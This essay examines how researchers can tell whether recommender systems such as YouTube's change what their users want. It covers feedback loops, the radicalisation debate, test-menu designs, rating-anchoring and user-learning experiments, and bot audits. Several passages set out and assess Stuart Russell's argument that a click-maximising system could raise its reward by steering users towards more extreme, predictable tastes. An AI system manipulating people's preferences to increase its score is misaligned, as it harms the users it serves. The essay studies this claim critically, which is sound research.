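# How to tell whether an optimising system is shifting its users' preferences

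## What would it mean for a system to change what its users want?

A recommender is software that selects and orders items for each user of a service, such as the next video on YouTube or the posts in a Facebook feed. It is one kind of optimising system, which is software that chooses its outputs to raise a measured score. For recommenders, the score is usually clicks or the time people spend watching. Recommenders learn what to show from how people responded to earlier recommendations. Since about 2018, critics have argued that recommenders also change people, who come to want more of whatever they are shown. The companies mostly answer that they serve tastes people already had. Under either account, someone who sees a lot of a thing will watch a lot of it, so it is impossible to tell from viewing figures alone which account is right.

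### The feedback loop

YouTube described its recommendation system in some detail in September 2021. In 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone much the same list. Later versions learned from each viewer's clicks. In 2012 the system also began using how long each viewer watched, because people often clicked on a video and soon left. It also learns from likes, dislikes, shares and one-to-five-star survey answers, and a model predicts the answers of viewers who don't fill in a survey. YouTube said that recommendations led to more viewing than subscriptions or searches did. YouTube's *Recommendations*, the company's public summary as of June 2026, lists much the same inputs.

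Most of these signals come from people reacting to the items on offer at the time, which an earlier version of the recommender often chose. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines this feedback loop as one in which people's choices determine the data that train the recommender, and the recommender's outputs influence their next choices.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe how a feedback loop could change a person. A user engages with some kinds of content more than others, so the recommender offers more of those kinds. The user's beliefs and preferences then drift towards that content, which makes the user even more selective, and the cycle repeats. Software controls only how engagement affects what the recommender offers. The other steps depend on human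 psychology and the rest of the person's life. Stray and colleagues expect the cycle to eventually level off, because people have limited hours and other sources of information.

A field experiment on a short-video platform showed much of this cycle. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign in which the platform boosted short videos of celebrities telling people to get some sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. They watched the videos during the campaign, and the recommender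 kept offering related ones afterwards.

Luo and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of an existing taste. They may well be right, and they offer evidence from the feeds against a pure novelty effect. But if people had acquired the taste during the campaign, they would also have watched more celebrity content and then been recommended more of it.

Few outsiders can run an experiment like that. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the field's reliance on simulation, in which researchers program the users as well as the recommender, to closed data and short observation periods. Their own simulations, which start from Amazon purchases of 2018 to 2020 and Last.fm listening of 2006 to 2008, show that a researcher who compares only the end points of different runs can get the direction of change wrong. Runs in which users accepted more recommendations could end with more varied individual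 consumption than runs in which they accepted fewer, yet within any one run, variety shrank over time.

### The claim that YouTube radicalised its viewers

The public argument grew quickly after the New York Times published the essay *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (Tufekci, 2018) in March 2018. Tufekci, a sociologist, reported that YouTube autoplayed white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial after she watched Donald Trump's rallies for an article. A new account that started with videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders was soon shown left-wing conspiracy videos. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Tufekci compared YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food until "our tastes adjust" and the diners ask for it.

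That last step is a claim about preference change, which the exercise did not test because the accounts recorded only what YouTube offered. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the exercise unscientific but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions.

The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (June 2019) followed one viewer, Caleb Cain, through a log of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. In late 2014, when Cain was a liberal college dropout, YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a talk-show host with a political agenda. By 2016 most of what Cain watched came from far-right channels. In 2018 YouTube began recommending left-wing rebuttals as well, and Cain later renounced the far right. This is a far better record than Tufekci's, and it includes Cain's testimony ("I was brainwashed").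 Still, nobody knows what Cain would have believed in 2016 with a different recommender, or with none. YouTube officials denied that the system steered people to extremes and said internal tests had found the opposite, but declined to share the data.

By then the company had changed the system. Kelleher (2019) reported in *Up Next* that on 25 January 2019, a day after a BuzzFeed investigation, YouTube announced it would recommend less "borderline" content: videos that come close to breaking its rules, and harmful misinformation such as miracle cures. The change applied to under 1 per cent of videos and began in the United States. People could still find the videos by searching, and a channel's subscribers could still get them as recommendations.

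YouTube published two figures for the policy's effect in 2019. In June, *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that US views of such content from recommendations had fallen by over 50 per cent. In December, *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported an average fall of 70 per cent in watch time from recommendations, excluding channels the viewer subscribes to, between the start of the policy in January and the period from 17 September to 14 October. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that nobody had independently checked the company's claims against behavioural data. Whatever the size of the change, viewing data from before and after 2019 come from different recommenders.

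### Four links

For a recommender to change what someone wants, an effect has to travel along a chain of four links:

1. what the system offers (exposure)
2. what the person then watches or reads (consumption)
3. what attitudes follow, meaning reported opinions or feelings about an issue, a group or a person
4. what the person wants afterwards, meaning what they would choose or rank higher from a given menu

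A person's tastes and opinions can change independently. Someone can acquire a taste for ultramarathon films without changing any opinion, or grow more hostile to a political party while still choosing the same cookery videos.

Tufekci's accounts give evidence about the first link, and YouTube's 2019 figures concern the second. Cain's log covers the second in great detail, but the evidence for the other two is mainly Cain's memory. Most academic studies also measure one or two links and infer the rest. In April 2023 Stray and colleagues wrote that the best studies of recommenders they knew of covered only one or two sides of the loop. They found some evidence for every step, but the effects were often small or confined to particular settings, and each research group used its own measures, so the findings did not combine into evidence for the whole loop.

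Inferring later effects in the chain from earlier ones is risky because an effect can stop at any point. People scroll past much of what a feed offers, and they watch things they disagree with. Stray and colleagues cite a finding that visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo News to visit the New York Times site in the same month, though presumably few of them visited the Times to be persuaded.

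### Compared with what?

A preference shift is the causal effect of using one system rather than another on what a person wants. If W(A) is what a person wants after six months with system A, and W(B) is what the same person would want after six months with system B, the shift caused by A relative to B is W(A) − W(B). Each person lives through only one of these histories, so the other is a counterfactual that can't be observed, however much data is collected about that person.

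Suppose a viewer would pick 5 far-right videos from a fixed menu of 100 in January and 12 from the same menu in June. Suppose also that under a different recommender the viewer would have picked 9 in June, because of an election or a new group of friends. The effect of the actual recommender, relative to the other one, is then 3 videos. A before-and-after comparison, however careful, would attribute all 7 extra videos to the recommender.

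Random assignment avoids this problem for groups. If chance decides who gets A and who gets B, two large groups will start out alike on average, so the later gap between their averages estimates the average effect. It does not give the effect on any individual. An average effect near zero is compatible with a large effect on a few people, which is the concern about radicalisation.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, start from the premise that any recommender will have some influence on preferences. If so, saying that a system changes its users is close to trivial, and it is more informative to compare its effect with that of a baseline. Their preferred baseline is a recommender that picks items at random, which approximates having no recommender. One could equally use a chronological feed (posts from followed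 accounts, newest first) or last year's ranking. The choice matters because a system might look harmful against one of these baselines and harmless against another.

Without random assignment, it is usually hard to distinguish selection, in which people seek content that fits them, from influence, in which the content changes them. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a paper from Facebook's research site, gives an example that contains both. Someone is curious about videos that others might find objectionable. The recommender offers some, the person watches, and the recommender offers more. So far this is selection, assisted by the recommender. If the person ends up seeking and liking such videos more than they otherwise would have, the extra liking is influence. A watch history looks the same in either case. *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee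 and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that such histories cannot show whether people reached a video because of the algorithm or their own preferences.

Knowing when attitudes were measured helps a little in distinguishing selection from influence. Chen and colleagues recorded Americans' browsing from July to December 2020 and found that a small group with high racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist YouTube channels. A survey had already measured that resentment in 2018, which favours the explanation that resentful people sought out the channels. But Chen and colleagues allow that YouTube may have radicalised susceptible people before its 2019 changes, in which case the 2018 survey came too late to measure their original attitudes.

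### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that a recommender manipulates its users may mean that it changes their preferences, that the change is harmful, or that the recommender is rewarded for the change. The first claim requires a comparison between two systems.

Judging whether a shift is harmful requires a standard as well as a measurement of the shift. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against simply preventing recommenders from changing preferences, because in many situations users consent to the change. For example, a system that kept tastes fixed would poorly serve someone who wants to start liking classical music. The paper proposes that recommenders learn users' meta-preferences, meaning what users want their own preferences to be. Evidence of harm would then have to include what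 users think of the change.

The claim about reward is the most ambitious. Its best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, who set it out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As he explained in a World Economic Forum podcast, the algorithm represents a person only as a record of what it showed them and whether they clicked. Training favours whichever rules for choosing the next item get the most clicks over the long run. A rule can get more clicks by matching a person's present tastes better, or by moving the person towards tastes that are easier to match. Russell argues that people with more extreme views click more predictably, so a system that maximises clicks could push people to extremes without any engineer intending it.

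As evidence for this, Russell (2023) cited theoretical analysis and simulations in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*. He relied on "common sense" for the link between extremity and predictability, and said that company secrecy ruled out large-scale tests. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

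*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives two conditions for a system to have an incentive to change a user's opinion: the content it selects must influence the opinion, and the changed opinion must influence the system's score. A designer can do little about the first condition but can remove the second by choosing a different score. The first can also hold without the second, and Carroll and colleagues note that even short-sighted recommenders, which aim only to satisfy current desires, can influence users in systematically undesirable ways. So proving that a system shifted its users' preferences would not show that the shift improved its score.

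In a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that existing ones did, since any gain from changing people would be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already click on. The post also distinguished changing what people want from giving them new information, such as showing them a channel they didn't know existed.

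One commenter, reallyeli, asked whether training would still produce a recommender that serves extreme political videos if those videos did not make viewers more predictable. It probably would, because the videos get immediate clicks. If so, extreme recommendations are no evidence for Russell's mechanism, even where they do change people. Evidence would have to come from testing whether the system makes such recommendations because changing people increases its later reward.

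The New York Times reported in 2019 that Google's researchers had built a YouTube recommender with reinforcement learning, which trains a system on rewards accumulated over time, to raise long-run engagement. "We can really lead the users toward a different state," one of them, Minmin Chen, told a conference that February. YouTube confirmed that it used the method but said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by correcting a bias towards popular videos. A "different state" may mean nothing worse than an interest in a new kind of video, but the report does establish that YouTube was using the kind of long-run training that Russell's argument requires.

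### The research designs

Apart from simulation, researchers have relied mainly on five designs:

- A bot account, or sock puppet, follows a script and records what the platform recommends to it.
- A panel is a sample of real people whose viewing researchers record over months or years.
- A browser extension, which volunteers install, can capture what the platform offered them as well as what they watched.
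- A counterfactual bot copies a real user's viewing history and then follows a fixed rule, so that researchers can compare its path with the user's.
- A randomised trial assigns people to different feeds or recommendations by chance and compares what they later do, think or choose.

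## How can a change in what people want be told from a change in what they are shown?

Most of these designs record choices, such as clicks, plays and likes. Choices depend both on people's preferences and on the menu, meaning the items on offer at that moment. If a growing share of someone's clicks goes to politics, they may have become more interested in it or the menu may now contain more of it, and the clicks alone don't show which.

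### Two users with the same clicks

Suppose a recommender offers ten items at a time, two of them political. A user who likes every item equally makes 20 per cent of their clicks on political items. If the recommender then starts offering six political items in ten, that share rises to 60 per cent, although the user's preferences have not changed.

A second user starts in the same place and is still shown two political items in every ten, but comes to weight each political item six times as heavily as any other item. The two political items now have a total weight of 12 and the other eight have a total weight of 8, so political items again get 60 per cent of the clicks (12/20).

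To tell these users apart, a researcher can give both the same test menu of five political items and five others. The first user picks politics half the time, while the second picks it about 86 per cent of the time (30/35).

| | Political items on the usual menu | Weight on a political item | Political share of clicks | Political share on the test menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both users at the start | 2 in 10 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
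| First user later | 6 in 10 | 1 | 60% | 50% |
| Second user later | 2 in 10 | 6 | 60% | 86% |

More generally, if a user gives a political item w times the weight of a non-political one, and the menu holds p political items and q others, the odds of a political click are w × p/q. Both users have odds of 1.5, the first from 1 × 6/4 and the second from 6 × 2/8. Clicks alone reveal only the product of w and p/q, so an analyst also needs a record of the menus to solve for w.

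The formula treats all political items as interchangeable, but a recommender is designed to find the ones a particular user will like. Suppose it keeps offering two political items in ten but replaces two dull ones with two about the user's home town. The user clicks more, the formula gives a higher w, and the researcher reports a preference shift when only the items have improved. So a test menu has to keep the items themselves constant, as well as the proportions.

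Even then, the test menu shows that the second user changed, but not why. To attribute a change to a recommender, researchers would have to randomly assign users to different systems and then give each group the same test menu.

### Measuring a preference away from the recommender

Test menus are the most direct measure. They show everyone either the same fixed list or a random draw from the same pool. A platform can insert one into its ordinary feed, though people will usually like a random feed less than a personalised one. A purely random draw from a site as large as YouTube would contain hardly any political videos, so researchers would need to fix the number of political items and draw at random within each kind. Outsiders can put a test menu in a survey instead, but respondents then know that somebody is studying their choices, and ticking a title takes less commitment than spending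 an evening watching it.

Another problem is that choices from a test menu depend on knowledge as well as taste. After six months with a feed full of politics, a person knows which political channels are good and may pick one they recognise. The test would count this new choice as a preference shift, but the person may only have gained information, which zdgroff's post distinguishes from a change in wants. Filling the menu with channels that neither group has come across would reduce the problem.

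Researchers can avoid menus by surveying people before and after they use a system, asking what they would like to see more of, or how they feel about a group or a party. But people may not know what they want, or may not admit it. They may also start to use the rating scale differently. Someone who has watched hundreds of extreme videos may come to call videos moderate that they would once have called extreme, so an unchanged answer can hide a change in what they want. Most surveys in this field also ask about attitudes rather than tastes. YouTube's satisfaction surveys still depend on the menu, because viewers rate videos they have already watched there.

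Behaviour off the platform is useful evidence because the platform's recommender does not choose the options there. If people who use a feed full of politics also start buying political books, the purchases are hard to explain by the feed's selection of posts. But search engines, shops and other social networks have their own recommenders, some of which learn from the same person's browsing, so behaviour there can also reflect what people are shown. A new taste may also appear only on the platform. For example, people may want short comedy videos only on the app that supplies them, and a lack of change elsewhere would then not be evidence that the app had no effect.

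Researchers can also remove the system and keep watching its users. If two groups used different recommenders for six months and then both moved to the same one, a lasting difference between them suggests a durable change, though not necessarily in the people. The platform keeps its records of what each user did, and users keep their earlier subscriptions, so two people on the same recommender can still get different feeds. A chronological feed doesn't solve this, because the earlier recommender may have suggested some of the accounts a user follows. New accounts would remove these differences only briefly, because the recommender would start learning again from the first click. If the difference between the groups fades, people's tastes may never have changed, or the new feed may have changed them back.

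Combining these measures helps because their weaknesses differ, though researchers seldom have all three. If a person picks more political items from a common menu, reports more interest in politics and reads more about it elsewhere, their preferences have probably changed.

### Predicted ratings pull people's own ratings

Another difficulty is that a recommender can affect the ratings used to measure what people want. Many services show users a prediction of how much they will like something. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reported three laboratory experiments on how these predictions affect the ratings people give afterwards.

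In one experiment, people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five stars. Before watching, some read that a recommender system expected them to give it 4.5 stars, and others read that it expected 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. People who saw the high prediction gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, those who saw the low one gave it 2.78, and those who saw no prediction gave it 3.22. The groups had only about 30 people each, but the difference in ratings between the high and low groups was statistically significant.

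The timing of the prediction made no significant difference. People who saw it only after the episode finished gave average ratings of 3.43 and 2.88. The prediction can't have changed how much these people enjoyed watching, so it changed either their judgement of the episode afterwards or only the number they wrote down. Trust mattered more. When the researchers described the system as in an early stage of development, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer significant.

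The second experiment used a working recommender, which predicted each person's ratings from their own answers about other shows. The researchers raised the displayed prediction by 1.5 stars for one group and lowered it by 1.5 stars for another. Relative to the true predictions, the two groups' ratings differed by about half a star. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions distorted by varying amounts, and each star of distortion moved the ratings by about a third of a star.

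Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that preference ratings are malleable. The ratings did shift, but people gave them within minutes of seeing a prediction, and the experiments did not test whether a high prediction made anyone choose more sitcoms the following month. The results are better evidence about a serious measurement problem than about lasting tastes. If a platform starts displaying higher predictions between a first survey and a second, its users' ratings will probably rise even if they like everything as much as before.

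The simplest remedy is to hide predictions when asking for ratings. Redesigning the display helps less. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, the same group found that graphical displays reduced the bias more than numerical ones did, but that no design removed it completely.

### People click to steer the recommender

Clicks and likes have a different problem because people know the recommender is learning from them. Someone may enjoy a song but not press "like", to avoid getting many similar songs. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call this strategization in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, and tested for it with a music player they built.

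The study recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions. The player drew songs at random from the same pool for everyone, so what people did had no effect on which songs came next. Only the instructions differed between groups. Before the second session, some people read that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and the rest got no information about how it learned.

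People in the first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and people in the second group 6.4. The instructions were assigned at random, so the groups should have had similar taste in music, and the songs came from the same pool. Someone who compared the two groups' likes without knowing about the instructions might have concluded that one group was far more interested in the music.

Cen and colleagues argue that participants were not just doing what the experimenters seemed to want. The instructions about listening time did not mention likes, yet people who read them gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than people who got no information. A separate instruction was also varied, so that half the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end and the other half believed the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Those who expected recommendations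 gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to train the algorithm.

The experiment counted likes and dislikes together, so it could detect more feedback but not false feedback. A researcher who looked only at which songs people preferred might have found the groups much alike. The evidence that people misreport their tastes comes from the survey afterwards. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they love punk and wanted more of it ("Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm"). Another presses "like" on YouTube for things they don't enjoy, and "dislike" for things they do, so that the site can't pigeonhole them. About 47 per cent of participants described strategising on the platforms they normally use. That figure is rough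 because it is an average over ten sessions in which ChatGPT classified the written answers, and the results varied a lot between sessions.

A random menu removes one source of error but leaves another. If two recommenders give their users different ideas about how the systems learn, the users may click differently on identical menus even when their tastes are the same. Cen and colleagues give a commercial example, in which a new algorithm might get more likes because people like its suggestions less and are trying harder to correct it. Researchers who use a test menu could reduce this risk by ensuring that the answers don't affect anyone's recommendations and telling users so beforehand.

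The survey answers also complicate the use of off-platform records. Several participants use private browsing for things they don't want the algorithm to know about, and some keep separate accounts, so a record of one account would miss some of their activity. One participant searches Google for products they are interested in because they expect to see advertisements for those products afterwards, so even a search on another site can be an attempt to steer a recommender.

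### When the system learns and the user does not

A recommender keeps a profile of each user, usually a long list of numbers estimated from past behaviour. The profile can change a great deal while the person's preferences stay the same. The system has little data about a new user, so it may recommend whatever is popular. A month later, it has hundreds of observations and can recommend videos about restoring old tractors to someone who has always liked old tractors. That person's feed and viewing history have narrowed because the system has better estimates of their tastes, which haven't changed. So a platform that finds its users' profiles drifting towards politics can't conclude from this alone that the users' preferences are changing.

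Companies run into this when they try to predict the long-run effect of a change to their product from a short experiment. People may click on a new feature because it is new and then lose interest, or may take weeks to get used to it. Engineers call such changes in people's responses user learning. Google researchers published a design for measuring it in 2015, the Cookie-Cookie-Day experiment, which they used to study whether people learn to notice or ignore advertisements. (A cookie is a small file that identifies a browser, and here it stands for a user.)

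One group of cookies gets the new version of the product every day. For comparison, the experimenters draw a fresh random set of cookies each day and give them the new version for that day only. On day 30 both groups see the new version, but the first has had 29 days to get used to it. If the first group clicks less, the experimenters attribute the difference to user learning.

Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems*, showed that this design is biased when the product is personalised. In their model, a treatment's effect can change over time because users learn about the treatment and because the system personalises what it offers them. By day 30 the system has 29 days of data on how the first group behaved with the new version, while its data on the comparison users come from the old version. The two groups therefore differ in both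 their experience and their profiles, and the experiment's estimate of user learning includes the effects of both differences.

A simplified version of the model shows how this happens. Let Y(u, s) be average viewing on day 30, where u is the state of the user and s is the state of the system's profile. Write 1 for a state that the new version has shaped over 29 days, and 0 for a state that it has not. The experiment measures Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which splits into two parts:

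Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the user's learning, with the profile held fixed. The second is the effect of personalisation on a user who has learned nothing. Suppose people in the long-running group watch for 12 minutes, newly assigned people watch for 10, and inexperienced users with the updated profiles would have watched for 13. Personalisation then added 3 minutes and user learning took away 1. The experiment's estimate of user learning is the difference between the two groups, an increase of 2 minutes, which has the wrong sign.

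More data from the same design would not help, because nobody in it has an experienced user's habits and a fresh profile, or a new user's habits and an established profile. Munro and colleagues propose experiments that create these missing combinations by changing the personalisation. For example, a platform could give some long-running users recommendations based only on data from before the experiment. In simulations, these designs recovered the right effects. Outside researchers could not run the experiments on a real platform without the company's help.

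*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes an alternative, used by Microsoft, that needs no special comparison group. This method estimates user learning from how a treatment's effect changes during an ordinary experiment. If the change is significant, the usual advice is to run the experiment longer, until the effect settles. Munro and colleagues point out that this method also assumes no personalisation. In a personalised feed, a longer experiment gives the system, as well as the users, more time to learn.

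User learning is also broader than preference shift, since it includes finding out where the buttons are. So even an experiment that perfectly isolated user learning would need a test menu, or something like it, to show that people wanted different things.

### One celebrity video and eight weeks of follow-up

The sleep-reminder campaign that Luo and colleagues studied is a good real case because they had records of both what the feed offered and what people played. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which randomly assigned 10 per cent of its users to it. The researchers analysed 100,000 of those users and 100,000 of the rest, during the campaign and for eight weeks afterwards.

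Twenty-eight celebrities recorded the reminder clips, which were mostly under 30 seconds long. The late-night boost added a bonus to the clips' ranking scores. The bonus ended for each person once one clip had appeared in their feed, so the campaign directly gave anyone at most one extra celebrity video, compared with the roughly 400 videos the average user gets a day. In the campaign group, 18.5 per cent of people received a clip, against 2.3 per cent of the comparison group.

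The campaign group's late-night use was still 6.9 per cent higher in the first week after the campaign and 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth. Total use was roughly 1 per cent higher for the first six weeks, but the difference was not statistically significant after that. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no effect, as one would expect if the campaign worked only through the late-night feed.

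These are averages over everyone in the campaign group, most of whom never received a clip. For people who received one because of the campaign, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by about 93 per cent in the campaign week. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short video encouraging people to go to bed, and they acknowledge that their effects look unusually large compared with those of other platform experiments.

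Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the campaign caused the increase, but not whether the platform had learned about its users or the users had acquired a new taste. The follow-up does not distinguish between these explanations either, because the platform removed the bonus but kept the data it had collected while the bonus was in place.

Luo and colleagues separated the two by splitting viewing in each of 38 categories into the number of videos the system recommended and the fraction of those videos that people played (the "conversion rate"). If the platform had updated its estimate of what users liked, its recommendations should have shifted towards celebrity videos and related categories. If the clips had worked like advertisements and made people keener on celebrities, people should also have played a larger fraction of the related videos they were offered.

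Recommendations did shift in that way. The more closely a category had been associated with celebrity content in people's feeds before the experiment, the more its share of recommendations grew (p < 0.001). Conversion rates rose in almost every category, but the increases were not significantly related to this association (p = 0.23). Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform learned, and that conversion rose broadly because the platform also got better at picking videos within each category.

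This is reasonable evidence that the platform's picture of its users changed, but much weaker evidence that the users' tastes stayed the same. The relationship for conversion rates was also positive, at about a fifth of the size of the one for recommendations, and with only 38 categories a p-value of 0.23 can't rule out a modest effect. Conversion for celebrity entertainment rose by 1.2 per cent during the campaign and by 0.8 per cent over the following eight weeks. Either better selection of videos or a slightly greater liking for celebrities would produce that increase. As in the home-town problem, the groups were shown different videos, and the conversion rate adjusts only for how many videos were on offer.

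The details of the feed don't fit a new interest in celebrities especially well either. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations was only 0.6 per cent higher in the campaign group, at about 2.04 per cent of the feed rather than 2.03. The share for games rose by 3.9 per cent. Luo and colleagues expected the biggest shift towards celebrity videos among people who had been offered a moderate amount of them before, since the system would have most to learn about those people. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

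They also say they can't fully rule out that the clips made people fonder of the platform in general. Their best evidence against this is that people didn't watch more live streams, which are outside the short-video recommender. This evidence has little bearing on whether people acquired a taste for a particular kind of short video.

They would have learned more by having both groups choose from the same menu. On their account, people already liked celebrity videos and the platform had failed to notice. If so, the campaign changed only the system's estimate of users' tastes, and both groups should choose celebrity videos equally often from that menu, even in the eighth week. If the campaign group chose them more often, the campaign would have changed the users as well. The platform could have checked by showing a few thousand people from each group the same randomly drawn feed for one session.

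## What can automated test accounts establish?

Researchers outside a platform can rarely show two groups of people the same menu, but they can use bot accounts to create users whose preferences never change. If the recommendations change while a bot's script stays the same, a change in the bot's preferences can't be the reason. In the odds formula w × p/q, the bot's fixed preferences keep w constant, so researchers can observe changes in p/q, the mix of items on offer.

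### The steps of an audit

Most bot audits of YouTube follow much the same procedure:

1. Researchers create the bots, each with its own account or its own browser cookies, so that the platform can recognise it from one visit to the next.
2. They train each bot by having it play chosen videos, from which the platform builds a profile.
3. They record what the platform recommends, either on the homepage or next to a starting video called the seed.
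4. The bot follows the recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always playing the top one, and records the new recommendations at each step.
5. The researchers score the recommended videos, for example by political slant, and compare groups of bots.

If two groups of automated accounts differ only in the videos used to train them, any difference beyond chance in what the platform offers them is an effect of that training. This is a real experiment, but it tests the platform rather than its users. In the earlier notation, a bot audit changes s, the state of the system's profile, but there is no u, the state of the user.

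The training doesn't always work, so some researchers check whether it has. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), bots searched for partisan channels and watched their videos. Before starting the main measurements, the researchers checked that the bots' feeds had become partisan.

### Bots with no viewing history

Ledwich and Zaitsev's *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), the best-known audit to reject the radicalisation story, used no trained accounts. Ledwich and Zaitsev classified 816 political channels and used software to record, every day, what YouTube recommended alongside the channels' videos to an anonymous visitor who had watched nothing. The data go back to January 2018, and the paper appeared in December 2019.

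They wanted to know how often viewers saw each recommendation, which only YouTube knows, so they estimated it:

impressions from A to B = (recommendations from A to B ÷ all recommendations from A) × views of A × 10

The factor of 10 is the number of recommendations they counted per video. If a video had 1,000 views and a fifth of its recommendations led to B, the estimate would be 2,000 impressions.

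YouTube's recommendations favoured mainstream channels by this measure. About 51 per cent of recommendations from centrist and left-leaning mainstream media went to other channels of the same kind, and most of the rest went to large partisan outlets. Fox News received over half of the recommendations from other channels to the partisan right. Conspiracy and white identitarian channels received almost no recommendations. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube was more likely to steer people away from extremism than towards it.

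Critics objected at once, as Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization* reported. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that the design was flawed because the recommendations were generic, while the worry about YouTube is about personalised ones. Tufekci, whose essay Ledwich and Zaitsev had criticised, mocked the idea of studying recommendations without logging in.

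Ledwich and Zaitsev wrote that they did not expect a "drastic difference" for logged-in users, citing a description of the system by YouTube's engineers. But McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, pointed out that the same description lists watch history among the system's inputs. McCann thought the findings were valuable but limited to people new to the site. The impressions formula has the same weakness, because it multiplies a video's real audience, many of whom have long watch histories, by recommendations that only an anonymous visitor would get.

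An anonymous visitor's recommendations still depend on the current video, so Tubefilter (2019) overstated the criticism when it wrote that the algorithm was incapable of leading an anonymous user to increasingly radical content. The recommendations could have led from Fox News to white nationalists, and Ledwich and Zaitsev found that they mostly didn't. That is decent evidence that YouTube didn't send newcomers to extreme videos by default. It is little help in judging what the system offered Caleb Cain in 2016, after years of viewing and before YouTube's 2019 changes.

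Ledwich and Zaitsev also claimed to have refuted more than they measured. Three of the four claims they tested are about how recommendations "influence" viewers. Their only data on what viewers did were view counts, so the data could not support or refute a claim about influence.

Lack of personalisation was a common limitation at the time. Ribeiro (2019) acknowledged it for *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), which included simulated walks through YouTube's recommendations. Researchers still use untrained bots to learn what a site offers by default. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), for example, describes cookie-free bots that started from YouTube's French national news section between 17 January and 10 April 2022, during the presidential campaign.

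### A hundred thousand trained bots

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues answered the personalisation objection by training about 100,000 bots for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). They submitted the paper in August 2022, so the results describe YouTube around then or earlier.

Each bot belonged to one of five groups: very left, left, centre, right and very right. It watched 100 videos drawn at random from its group's pool, for 30 seconds each. The bots did not sign in, because Google requires a phone number for each account, but they kept their cookies.

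To score a video's slant, Haroon and colleagues found tweets that mentioned it and checked which well-known partisan accounts the tweets' authors followed. If the authors followed R such accounts on the right and L on the left, the slant was:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

The score runs from −1 to +1. With 30 accounts on the right and 10 on the left, it is 20/40, or +0.5, which falls in the "right" category (+0.2 to +0.6). Scores from +0.6 up count as "very right", and the left-hand categories mirror these. The formula scores a video's audience on Twitter instead of its content, so a video that conservatives shared to mock it could count as conservative, though Haroon and colleagues checked their scores against human-based ratings.

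On the homepage, most recommendations matched the training:

| Bots | Top recommendation in the same category | Top recommendation on the same side | First eight in the same category | First eight on the same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very left | 58.0% | 77% | 33.6% | 57.2% |
| Very right | 65.5% | 81.7% | 48.0% | 68.7% |

Many recommendations did not match the bots' political leanings. About 16 per cent of the very-left bots' top recommendations came from the right or very right, and about 8 per cent of the very-right bots' top recommendations came from the left or very left. For centre bots, 30.1 per cent of top recommendations were centrist and 44.4 per cent were right or very right.

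Haroon and colleagues read this last result, among others, as a sign of right-wing bias in the algorithm. In a smaller test, they trained just over thirty bots on equal shares of very-left and very-right videos, with some from the centre, and these bots also got mostly right-leaning recommendations. But YouTube may have had more right-leaning political videos than left-leaning ones, or the right-leaning ones may have been more popular. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what a baseline recommender, such as one that picks at random, would have offered the same bots.

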